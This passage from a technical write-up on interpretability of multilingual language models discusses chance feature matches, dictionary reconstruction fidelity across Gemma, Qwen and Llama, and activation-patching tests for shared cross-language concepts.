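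Some agreement will also arise by chance, because the method picks the best partners from thousands of candidates. With 1,000 sentences, the correlation between two unrelated features is typically within about 0.03 of zero, but the highest correlation among 10,000 unrelated candidates would be about 0.12. Features that fire on only a few sentences could match much more closely by chance. Zhou and Salhan plan to measure chance agreement by shuffling the sentences of one language before matching.

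### What the reconstruction leaves out

All the tests on features share one limit, which is that they can't see what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *Language Defaults Before Content* measures the fidelity of a reconstruction as

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

| Model | Fidelity at the last token | Squared length missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.2% to 1% |
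| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.45 to 0.73 | 7% to 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 to 0.55 | 20% to 55% |

A dictionary with a reconstruction error of only 1% could contain one clean shared feature and still miss the difference between two languages. If a concept accounts for a tenth of an activation's squared length, and its directions in the two languages have a cosine of 0.9, a shared feature midway between them misses 5% of that tenth, or 0.5% of the total. The Llama dictionaries' error is large enough to contain entire concepts.

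The study found a direct example of features missing a signal. In Gemma, patching whole activations at the layer where the switch to English happens made 76% to 97% of outputs English. Adding or removing the relevant dictionary features left that share at 0% to 5%, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features and at two steering strengths. The 50 most relevant decoder directions captured about 80% of the squared length of the English direction at layer 13, but only about half at layers 15 and 16, where the English direction had its effect.

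By contrast, for closely related languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, 50 decoder directions captured more than 90% of the difference at layers 24 and 25. Changing those features didn't switch the output language, but patching the whole activation rarely did either, so the model probably determines the output language at other tokens or layers. Finding a clean feature for a distinction therefore doesn't show where the model makes that distinction.

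In Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, the reconstruction error also carried useful information. Adding all the crosscoder's chat features to the original model's activations closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over full responses. Using the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more.

A test for shared concepts can check whether the dictionary misses part of a concept by splitting each patch in two. After copying a concept from Thai into English with the whole activation, the researcher repeats the patch with only the dictionary's reconstruction of that activation, and again with only the reconstruction error. If the concept transfers with the reconstruction alone, the dictionary contains what the model uses, so a count of shared features is at least a relevant measure. If it transfers only when the error is included, the dictionary is missing part of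 the Thai concept, so the absence of a Thai variant among its features is weak evidence about the model.
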